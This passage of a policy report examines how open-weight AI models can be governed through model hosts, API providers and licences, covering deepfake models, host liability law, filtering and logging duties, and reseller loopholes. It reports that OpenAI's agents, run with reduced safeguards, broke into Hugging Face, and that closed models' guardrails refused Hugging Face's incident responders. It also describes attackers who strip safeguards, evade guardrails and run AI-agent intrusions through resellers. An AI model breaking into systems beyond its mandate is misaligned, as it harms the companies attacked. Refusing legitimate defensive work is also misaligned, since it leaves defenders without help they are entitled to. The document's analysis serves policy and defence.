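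The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services based anywhere if they have links with the UK, such as a significant number of British users, as Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) explains. Services that block UK users avoid the cost of compliance, but Ofcom keeps them on a watchlist (Ofcom, 2025). After Ofcom began a programme on adult and messaging services in September 2026, several of the 25 services it contacted adopted a system that recognises reported intimate images by their hashes, while several others blocked UK users, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

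The block does little for a British woman whose face someone has put into a model, because people in other countries can still download models from the site and post the resulting images. The ban on depicting real people two months earlier protected her more because it applied everywhere.

### How many models imitate real people?

*Deepfakes on Demand* measured the supply before that ban. Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's own interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. The tag was a good guide because these models were almost always designed to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

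The researchers selected 15,349 reasonably popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both sites and labelled them by hand. About 2,080 variants imitated real people (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), and 96% of these depicted women. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images and instead inferred sexual purposes from names, tags and descriptions. These signs are imperfect because uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words.

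The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, of which 1,397 had uploaded only one model each. The other 1,407 accounts supplied about 96% of the total, including one that had uploaded 975 models. Closing the busiest accounts would therefore have removed many of the models, but Civitai would have had to close hundreds of accounts, since no small group was responsible.

A moderately skilled person can also recreate a deleted LoRA in an afternoon. Some uploaders said they had trained their models on as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a single powerful graphics card. A large language model such as Calder-1 is different because nobody can rebuild it at home.

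### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before it deleted them, and users had already begun to organise an archive. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, using a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had counted at least 50,000 deletions. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, cite the re-uploads as an example of one host's lax moderation undoing another's removals. They add that Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

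The copies had uninformative names, so someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not have found them. Users relied on a separate archive site that matched each deleted model with its new location.

Wang and colleagues studied this archive as part of a survey of eight sites, with data up to May 2026. They searched for 99 terms taken from the sites' policies and had GPT-5 classify each result from its description and sample images. They found 23,947 image models advertised for a use that at least one site restricts. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and agreed with about 88% of GPT-5's "harmful" labels.

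The count is based on a broad definition of "harmful". About three-quarters of the models generate sexual content, much of it lawful, and more than a third reproduce legally protected characters. Only 935 imitate real people. Each version of a model, and each copy on another site, is also counted separately.

The archive site accounted for 8,318 of the models, including 997 that were still available there after Civitai had removed them. The site publishes no content policy, and it links to most of the files rather than storing them. Wang and colleagues followed its links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 files in 942 repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models), uploaded by just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, so moderators and users had little information for judging the models. Hugging Face had marked only about 12% of the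 repositories as not suitable for all audiences.

They also report a "migration" after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, because a large share of the archive's entries date from the following day. This looks more like bulk copying than makers moving away, because new models of the kind they tracked kept appearing on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Those figures are little help in judging the ban on real people, which came a month later and affected only a small part of what they counted.

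### Does removal fail?

On a pessimistic reading, a deleted model simply moves to another platform. The 997 surviving models support this reading, as does Hugging Face's role. In December 2024, Hugging Face hosted about a tenth as many models of real people as Civitai did in the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled. Months later, it was storing thousands that Civitai had removed.

The same numbers can also be read more hopefully. If Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, roughly one in ten came back there. The total share is probably higher, because the archivists were still working and other copies may exist elsewhere. But newcomers would have found the copies on Hugging Face much harder to find than the originals. When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that it would make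 non-consensual AI pornography significantly harder to produce, at least temporarily.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that this friction prevents harm even though it does not stop a determined person. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill. Kamachee and colleagues compare the problem with film piracy, where one study found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is suggestive at best. A film fan who can't find a free copy can buy the film, but a boy who wants a deepfake of a classmate would not have found a ready-made model of that person anyway. He is more likely to use a website that generates a nude image from any photograph he uploads, and deleting celebrity models does not directly affect those websites.

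The researchers' better evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2, but version 1 was trained on them and the later SDXL appears to have been too. On Civitai, the researchers counted 37,075 sexually tagged models based on version 1, 19,015 based on SDXL and only 186 based on version 2. Users could have retrained version 2 to make sexual images, but mostly didn't. Other differences between the versions may have contributed, and users had an easy alternative in version 1. The figures show that inconvenience changes which model people choose, but not that people made fewer abusive images.

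Hosts can't count the images people make with a model after downloading it, and researchers have no figures for victims before and after Civitai's ban. Removal probably reduces casual use but does little to stop people who organise to keep copies. Reducing casual use is valuable for sexual deepfakes, because each additional casual user can mean another victim. It is much less valuable for a model that could help someone develop a pathogen, because one determined person who finds a copy may be enough to cause serious harm.

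Closing the 424 accounts would remove many other models along with the harmful ones. Two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues classified only 365 as harmful. Deleting both repositories would have removed more than 9,600 other models. Hash matching is more precise. The Zurich researchers' list already contained the hash of each model that Civitai had deleted, so Hugging Face could have checked its own files against the list without interpreting any images.

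### When does a host become liable?

American law gives hosts unusually strong protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which probably includes a model that a user uploads. Since a 1997 appeals ruling rejected a claim against America Online over anonymous defamatory posts, courts have generally held that a platform keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about the content. A woman who reports a model that generates her likeness and gets no reply therefore usually has no civil claim against the host for leaving it up.

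Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or cover copyright claims, and a host that receives a proper copyright notice must remove the infringing material or risk liability. The immunity is also weaker for a host that runs the model on its own servers, because the host then helps create the model's images instead of just storing a file.

Since May 2026, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which extends to AI-generated images. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the Act targets images once people share them. After a valid request, Civitai would have to delete an explicit sample picture from a model's page, but the Act does not mention the model that made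 it.

In the EU, a host's liability depends much more on what it knows. The Digital Services Act protects a host that stores illegal content, provided that it does not know about the content or acts quickly once it does. Every host must have a system that lets anyone report content, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, but a host that chooses to search for illegal content in good faith does not lose its protection for doing so.

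This system is harder to apply to models because it depends on whether the hosted material is illegal. An explicit picture of a child plainly is, but a LoRA that reproduces an actress's face might be used for satire, a consensual project or abuse, and the host would have to examine national law to decide. A host's duties under this system therefore grow mainly when a legislature makes the tool itself unlawful, and several have begun to do so.

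### Laws against the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A July amendment added both to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The Act's prohibitions bind companies that put an AI system on the market or into service and those that use one professionally, with penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The prohibitions also apply to open-source systems, because the Act's general exemption for those systems does not extend to prohibited ones.

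The AI Act's ban clearly covers a website that undresses photographs. A LoRA on Hugging Face is a harder case, because the Act distinguishes a model from the finished system built around it with an interface and other software. Someone who uploads only the file could argue that it is not yet a system. The host isn't the developer either, so the ban affects it mainly through the Digital Services Act. If a regulator or victim reports a complete undressing tool in a repository, the host now has good reason to regard it as illegal and must remove it to keep its protection from liability. A site that runs such a tool for visitors could itself breach the ban. Private users mostly fall outside the AI Act and are subject to national criminal law instead.

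British law targets the tool more directly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or file designed or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. A modifier who trains such a LoRA commits the offence, and so does a user who only keeps a copy. The developer of a general image model does not, unless they made or adapted it for that purpose. A host could count as supplying the file, but the government's bill included an exception for hosts that do not know about the file and remove it promptly once they do.

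The same Act also strengthened British rules on removing intimate images. Fanvue, a subscription site for creators, cites it and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in its *New Policy* (2026) as the reason for a single removal procedure in both countries. Like the American duty, that procedure covers images, not models.

California's AB 621 allows lawsuits over sexual deepfakes made or distributed without consent. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to avoid hosting such material and to remove it on notice. AB 621 also covers companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running. If a public prosecutor sends such a company evidence and it does not stop supporting the service within 30 days, AB 621 presumes that it is helping to break the law. This rule fits cloud companies and payment processors better than model hosts, since a website that has already downloaded its model no longer needs the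 host. A host could also invoke Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws.

According to Kamachee and colleagues, Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue the developer or provider of image-generation technology that people used for deepfakes, if the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. Stability AI could face such a claim over an open-weight model, and the outcome would depend on what counts as reasonable when users can switch off a filter. Having filtered the training data would be the strongest defense, given what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.

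In Germany, ordinary criminal law may already apply to people who provide models. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) analysed scenarios in which someone uses a generative model to make realistic child abuse images. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office helped lead the legal analysis. The user is the main offender, but a developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative may be guilty of assisting. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, and employees below the legal representative would not normally be liable for the company's conduct.

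Liability depends on intent. A developer has sufficient intent if they recognise that people may use the model for this purpose and accept it, which German lawyers call conditional intent. Carelessness is enough only if a statute says so. A court would infer intent from circumstances such as the model's purpose, the developer's expertise, the content moderation and any features that make it easy to share the results. It would therefore be much more likely to find intent if a developer trained a model on nude images and omitted every filter than if they published a furniture-catalogue model.

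The scenarios treat uploading a model to Hugging Face or Civitai as the model provider's act, and the host is not one of the main actors. A manager at the host could still be liable under the general rule on assisting a crime if they knew that a particular model served a criminal purpose and deliberately left it up. Until the host has that knowledge, EU law protects it from both criminal and civil liability.

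| Law | Host that only stores the file | Developer or modifier | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | Indirectly, after notice | Yes, if it offers a prohibited system; doubtful for a bare model file | Professional users; private users under national law |
| UK offence for tools that make child abuse images | Only if it knows and fails to act | Yes, if the tool is made or adapted for this | Yes, for possession alone |
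| California AB 621 | Possibly after a prosecutor's notice, subject to Section 230 | Yes, if it runs a deepfake pornography service or knowingly helps one | Yes, for making or sharing images |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Unclear, subject to Section 230 | Yes, without reasonable safeguards | Not under the provision on technology |
| German criminal law | Managers, if they know and intend to assist | Yes, as assistants, if intent is proved | Yes, as the main offender |
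| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | For images, within 48 hours; not for models | Not for making a model | Yes, for publishing images |

### A duty that hosts could meet

A law ordering hosts to keep every harmful model off their sites would fail for the same reasons as a law requiring permanent refusals. Hosts often can't tell what a file does, and they can't recognise every altered copy. Smaller sites might follow Civitai's example and block users in the country that passed the law.

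A narrower duty is practical. A host could keep the hash of each model it removes for a serious breach, refuse exact copies and share the list with other hosts, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend. It could also give people a simple way to report models that depict them, set a deadline for answering, and suspend accounts that repeatedly upload removed files. Uploaders would need a right of appeal, because a shared list would spread one site's mistakes to the others. The law should also define which breaches put a model on the list. Otherwise, every site could end up enforcing Civitai's ban on harmless portraits, which Civitai adopted to satisfy payment companies.

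For Calder-1, such a duty would stop someone from re-uploading the same stripped copy after a host had removed it, but a newly modified version would stay online until somebody reported it. The duty would work better against the large archives of image models. The archive site that Wang and colleagues studied has no content policy and might ignore any law, but thousands of its links lead to files on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted those files and blocked identical copies, the links would stop working whether or not the archive's owners cooperated.

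## What can API providers be required to do?

An API provider sends its customers a model's outputs, not the model itself. The provider therefore has much of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights, though only over its own copy. A hosting platform, by contrast, loses track of a model once someone downloads it.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a customer opens an account to use the large Calder-1 through an API. The provider can ask for anything from an email address to a passport. It then issues a key, a long password that the customer's software attaches to every request. The provider can use the key to identify which account sent a request, so it can count that account's use, slow its requests or block it.

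A filter can check each request before Calder-1 processes it. The filter may be the same guard model that Calder Labs ships with the weights, but an API customer can't remove it. The provider can also check Calder-1's answer. The provider can hold back the whole answer until the check is finished, which makes the customer wait, or send the words as they are generated and cut the answer off if the filter flags it.

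The provider can also log requests, which helps because a harmful project rarely fits into one request. Someone breaking into a company might ask for a network scan, then a script that tries passwords, then help with an error message. A system administrator might ask for any of these, but a reviewer who sees all of them together on one account has a better chance of recognising an attack. The provider can then close the account and update its filter, and the update applies immediately to every customer.

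A company that rents out bare servers sees much less of how a model is used. The customer loads Calder-1 and sends requests straight to the rented machine, usually over an encrypted connection. The company knows who paid and how long the chips ran, but it normally can't see the requests, so it can't filter them. It can still switch the machine off after a complaint.

Some providers will also run a modified model that a customer uploads. The customer may have removed Calder-1's refusals, but requests and answers still pass through the provider's servers, so the provider's own filters keep working. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper that rates 20 ways of governing models in use, finds that controls outside a model can persist after fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside it. A law could require the provider to test each uploaded model with harmful requests and put stricter filters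 around any model that answers them.

### Which duties could an inspector verify?

According to *Beyond Training*, 15 of the 20 mechanisms already exist in commercial products. It bases its ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A start-up that rents a few servers to sell access to Calder-1 may have none of these products, although it could buy or copy some.

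Even a highly rated mechanism can fail against a determined opponent. The paper considers 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles: developer, provider, user and modifier. It rates filters adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. No mechanism is adequate against a provider that has a state's resources and wants to deceive the inspector.

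The readiness column below follows the paper's ratings. The suggested checks are ones that a regulator could carry out.

| Duty | Readiness | How an inspector could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and link requests to them | In use | Try to open accounts with false details; inspect records | Privacy; customers who give up at sign-up |
| Filter requests and answers | In use | Send test requests from ordinary accounts | Computing, delay and wrongly blocked work |
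| Limit how fast each customer can use the model | In use | Exceed the limit from a test account | Slower service for large lawful users |
| Cut off a customer or a whole model | In use | Order a drill | Lawful users lose service after a mistake |
| Prove with protected hardware which model produced an answer | Two to three years away | Check the hardware's signed record | New engineering |
| Prove the same thing mathematically | Five to ten years away | Check the proof | Far more computing than providers could afford |

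The last two duties would expose a provider that passed inspection with one version of Calder-1 but sold customers another. Until these duties are practical, an inspector has to rely on surprise tests and access to the provider's systems.

Filtering can add little computation for a large model. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the large Calder-1 uses all 300 billion parameters for each token, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads every request and answer once adds less than 3% to the computation. For the small Calder-1, with 20 billion parameters, the same guard model adds 40%. A rule requiring the same filtering from every provider would therefore place the largest relative burden on cheap services built on small models, which are often less dangerous.

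Storing logs is cheap, and the main drawback is the loss of privacy. Pellworth's customers send it confidential contracts, and a hospital's requests may contain patients' records. *Beyond Training* cites a warning that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users much more than monitoring a training run. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but lets some customers choose no retention. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models that it hosts.

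A law that made every provider keep every request for 30 days would end such exceptions. Some hospitals and law firms would respond by running Calder-1 themselves, where no provider could filter anything. A better rule would require providers to filter requests as they arrive and keep only the flagged ones, along with basic records of who used the service and how much. This would lose some evidence of attacks made up of innocent-looking steps, because the early steps may never trigger the filter.

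### What providers do now

Providers differ most in how much they let customers decide. AWS sells an optional filter that customers configure. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block four kinds of content, such as harassment and dangerous material, but keeps its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data on. OpenAI offers a free checking service that other companies can call before or after using a model. Anthropic applies its own filters on its servers without showing customers how they work.

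The same model can already have different safeguards depending on who provides it. When Google's cloud customers send images to Anthropic's models, Google checks them for suspected child abuse material, in addition to the filters Anthropic applies. The differences are probably larger for open-weight models, because each provider chooses its own filters. No one seems to have published a study that compares how several providers of the same open-weight model handle the same harmful requests.

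Such a study would be easy to do. Researchers could send each request many times, since answers vary, and run the same model without filters on their own server for comparison. If the provider's version refused more often, the cause would probably be its filters or instructions rather than the weights.

Customers may not know which provider's safeguards apply to them. On OpenRouter, several providers can serve the same model, and requests may switch between them depending on the customer's settings (一色, 2026, *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*). When Ollama, best known for software that runs models at home, added Kimi K3 to its paid cloud service in August 2026, it advertised hosting in the United States and Europe and no data retention. Customers worried about sending data to China will value that promise, but retaining no data also leaves less evidence of misuse.

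Providers may be able to reduce this conflict between privacy and monitoring. 一色 reports that OpenAI announced a method that month for detecting abuse while retaining no customer data. If the method works and smaller companies can use it, a legislature would have less reason to choose between them.

### How much use would a rule cover?

Many Americans who use open-weight models already do so through APIs. Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare that the November House report on Chinese models used OpenRouter's data. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 but exceeded 30% in every week from early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

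These figures have two opposing biases. They probably overstate the share of open-weight models in all API traffic, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and its data don't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the data also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, and the House report warns that spending on services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

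How much open-weight use a rule on API providers would cover depends on the share that goes through an API. OpenRouter's data can't show that share, because every request it records goes through one. The rule would cover two-thirds of open-weight use if people process half as many tokens on their own machines as they buy from providers, but only a third if they process twice as many. In a report it co-wrote, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls much of the use of Chinese models "hard to track", so nobody can yet say which case is closer to the truth.

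The companies the committee investigated use these models in different ways. Airbnb said its limited use of Chinese models goes through approved American vendors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. DoorDash told the committee that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, which suggests that it handles at least some of the files itself. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. A duty on API providers would probably cover Airbnb's use but could miss the other two, depending on where they run their models.

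API providers' filters probably cover a larger share of tokens for the large Calder-1 than for the small one, because few people can run the large model at home. But covering a given share of tokens doesn't mean preventing the same share of harm, since lawful companies account for most of the traffic and the people a filter is meant to stop have the strongest reason to avoid it.

### Did the DeepSeek hackers use an API?

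CrowdStrike's report on attacks in 14 countries can help show which route real attackers take. A Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. It used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of the organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A human operator set the goals and stepped in at decision points.

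ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, but the published accounts do not establish whether the group paid for an API or ran its own copy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". The word "commercial" hints at a paid service but may only describe the kind of company that made the models. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, adds that the group had a subscription to the second model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, but popular programs for self-hosting offer the same interface.

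A separate ARTEX case offers better evidence. From late September, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial companies and left records of the operation in publicly accessible folders. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through an API proxy or reseller. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike naming the likely reseller. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and the closed model Grok 4.6.

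So at least one serious attacker probably rented an open-weight model instead of downloading it. Renting is convenient and cheap. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At 18 cents per million, the lowest price that Straight Arrow News cites for Chinese models, those tokens would cost about $250.

An API provider could notice use on this scale. Anthropic's limit for its lowest tier of customers is 30,000 input tokens a minute, according to *Beyond Training*. One account at that limit would need 32 days to process 1.4 billion tokens, whereas an account at the top tier's limit of 10 million a minute would need less than two and a half hours. Agents send a lot of repeated text, and these times ignore any special treatment of it. An attacker could spread the work over many small accounts, but would then have to open them all without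 attracting attention. A law could require proof of identity for high limits while letting anyone buy a small amount with little more than a payment card.

Resellers seriously weaken any rule that requires API providers to know their customers. A reseller opens one account with the provider and passes on requests from hundreds of its own customers, so the provider checks the reseller's identity instead of theirs. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI about companies that copy American models by training on their answers, describes a grey market of such proxies. It also describes legitimate aggregators that automatically hide details about users, and customers whose software switches to another route when one provider blocks them. The duty to know customers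 should therefore extend to resellers. Resellers could check identities themselves and attach a code for each customer to every request, which would let the provider ban one person without learning that person's name.

Even so, an American law would not have reached DeepSeek's own service in China or a reseller that ignored the law. Attackers could also run their own copies of the model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars of computing, which an espionage group could afford. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings.

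Still, cost and inconvenience affect which models even experienced hackers use. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said in August that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek for its weak barriers to hacking and low running cost, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm had recorded no incidents involving the more capable Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them to run. TeamT5's chief analyst said that hackers also want Western models but have to work much harder to get past their guardrails. Some had succeeded, including a group that used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems. Filters at every major provider would probably push some attackers towards weaker models and others towards self-hosting, and stop few of them entirely.

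### Screening duties that already exist

The United States already requires some cloud companies to identify their customers, though for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, The Business Times reports.

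To follow the rule, a data centre has to know who its large customers are and whether they are Chinese companies, but it doesn't have to ask what they do with the chips. A Chinese developer training a harmless translation model could need a licensed data centre, while an American using a copy of Calder-1 with its safeguards removed to attack hospitals would not. The rule is also unlikely to affect someone who buys a few hundred dollars' worth of answers.

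An earlier proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, came closer to a general duty. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. *Beyond Training* notes that checks like these are easier for training than for API use, because a company that trains a large model is usually identifiable and rents many chips for a long time. API customers are far more numerous, and software sends most of their requests.

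American law already requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but does not require the service to search for it. A similar rule for cyberattacks would give careless providers an advantage, since a company that never looked at its traffic would have nothing to report. A duty to report cyberattacks would therefore need to be combined with at least a basic duty to filter.

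### When filters stop the defenders

The main drawback of filtering is that it also stops people doing legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions", Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC. The company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' guardrails blocked the analysis.

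The team switched to a version of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and used it to contain the attack. OpenAI took several days to trace the break-in to two of its models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test.

Hugging Face wrote afterwards that the closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the Chinese news agency ECNS. This is difficult to fix with a better filter, because the two may send identical text. A defender who pastes in malicious code and asks what it does looks much like an attacker asking whether it will work. Delangue also worried that a provider might flag a company's account during an incident. A ban could then leave the company without its main tool while it is still responding.

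David Sacks concluded that American companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This is a fair objection to filters that only a few companies apply. But it depends on the restrictions achieving nothing, and TeamT5's account suggests that they slow attackers down and push many of them to less capable models. Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for adding exceptions to filters than for dropping the filters.

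The obvious exception is verified access, where a provider confirms that a customer does security work, then relaxes its filters for that account and monitors it more closely. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic already limits its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work. Google requires customers to explicitly accept special terms before using certain advanced models on its cloud.

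Verified access works badly if a company applies for it only after an attack has begun. Hugging Face is well known and could probably have qualified in advance, but a small town's IT department may not have heard of the scheme, and an independent researcher abroad may have no employer to vouch for them. Attackers would also try to steal approved accounts. In an open market, a provider might approve almost anyone who paid.

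A law that requires filters could deal with part of this by setting common conditions. Security teams could register once and have every major provider recognise the registration. The law could also require providers to decide emergency applications within a few hours, and to have a person review the case before closing a registered team's account. This would be a modest expense for large providers. Small providers could rely on a shared register instead of checking each applicant themselves.

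Nvidia and 36 other technology companies prefer to give defenders their own tools. After the attack, Nvidia announced an alliance whose members share open models and security software that organisations can inspect, change and run on their own machines. This lets a company with spare servers and skilled staff respond to an emergency without depending on a provider's judgement. A smaller organisation would probably have to rent such a model through an API. If the law made every provider apply the same strict filters, with no exception for defenders, that organisation would meet the same refusals that Hugging Face did.

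## Can a licence bind the people who download a model?

A licence comes with the weights, so in principle it can bind people who run a model at home, whereas an API provider's rules apply only on its own servers. Calder Labs could let anyone use Calder-1 on condition that they keep the guard model running, do not use Calder-1 for hacking and pass the same terms on with every copy or modified version. Anyone who broke a condition would lose permission to use the model.

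Developers have presented licence restrictions to policymakers as a real safeguard. When the NTIA asked about the effects of open models in 2024, Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) recounts this exchange and examines whether American courts would enforce the terms. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expect most of these licences to be difficult to enforce.

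### What the licences require

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. These licences do not limit how people use the model, so someone who commits fraud with an MIT-licensed model breaks the law but does not breach the licence.

Responsible-AI licences (RAIL) also allow use and modification, but they ban listed uses and require derivative models to carry the same bans. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences that restrict use and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some bans are much broader. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", which would rule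 out some useful work.

Company licences combine use limits with commercial terms. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who distributes a model built with Llama must begin its name with "Llama" and include an attribution notice. The accompanying policy, reproduced by the licence collection ScanCode LicenseDB, bans impersonating people without consent and requires licensees to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system". The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out that Europeans get no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. If a licensee breaches the agreement, Meta may end it and require the licensee to delete the model, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*.

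Permissive licences are the most common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found traditional open-source licences on 61.5% of models on Hugging Face and RAIL licences on 12.1%. RAIL had grown quickly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that only 0.54% of the site's model repositories used the open version of RAIL in September 2022.

Leading developers differ on whether their licences restrict how a model is used. In 2025, prominent model families without use limits included Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi. OpenAI and DeepSeek have also used permissive licences, Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and MIT for R1, though DeepSeek's earlier models had a custom licence with use restrictions. Kimi K3 and Meta's Llama 4 have licences written by their developers. A user who dislikes Meta's list of banned uses can therefore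 choose a capable model that has none.

### Does the developer own the weights?

A copyright licence has force because copying without permission is illegal. If copyright does not protect Calder-1's weights, people can go on copying the model even after Calder Labs withdraws its permission.

Henderson and Lemley think American copyright probably does not cover model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who controls the creative elements of a work. Calder Labs' staff choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

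The best argument that copyright protects model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that someone wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. No court has settled whether copyright protects a large model's weights.

Other arguments for copyright in the weights are just as difficult. Calder Labs could argue that its selection of training data is a creative compilation, but it probably collected most of the data automatically from the internet. It would also have to argue that the weights contain the data, which copyright owners suing AI companies already allege. The program that loads the weights is easier to protect, but users can switch to another one.

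Lawyers who write licences are also unsure. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation calls weights "basically data", while Richard Fontana of Red Hat says applying permissive software licences to models is fairly straightforward. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework written for models. Better drafting helps most with permissive licences, because a developer can safely give away whatever rights it turns out to have, but can enforce a ban only if it actually holds a right that supports it.

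Even if copyright protects model weights, it may not support every ban in a licence. In American courts, a developer can bring an infringement claim over a broken licence term only if the term is a condition tied to the copyright itself. Otherwise, it can enforce the term only as a contract. A ban on spreading disinformation could easily be enforceable only as a contract because it has little to do with copying.

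### Has the downloader agreed to anything?

A contract can be binding without copyright, but only if the parties agree to it. American courts usually enforce online terms if a site displays them prominently, and Llama's official download page makes users accept its terms. If Pellworth accepted them there, it would have trouble denying that it had agreed.

Someone who downloads a copy from another account may never see the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. A contract binds only its parties, so Calder Labs might have a claim against the person who uploaded the copy but not against everyone who downloaded it.

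Federal copyright law can also override a state contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 a federal appeals court in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* enforced a software licence because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only those who agree to it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated its claim as an attempt to control copying.

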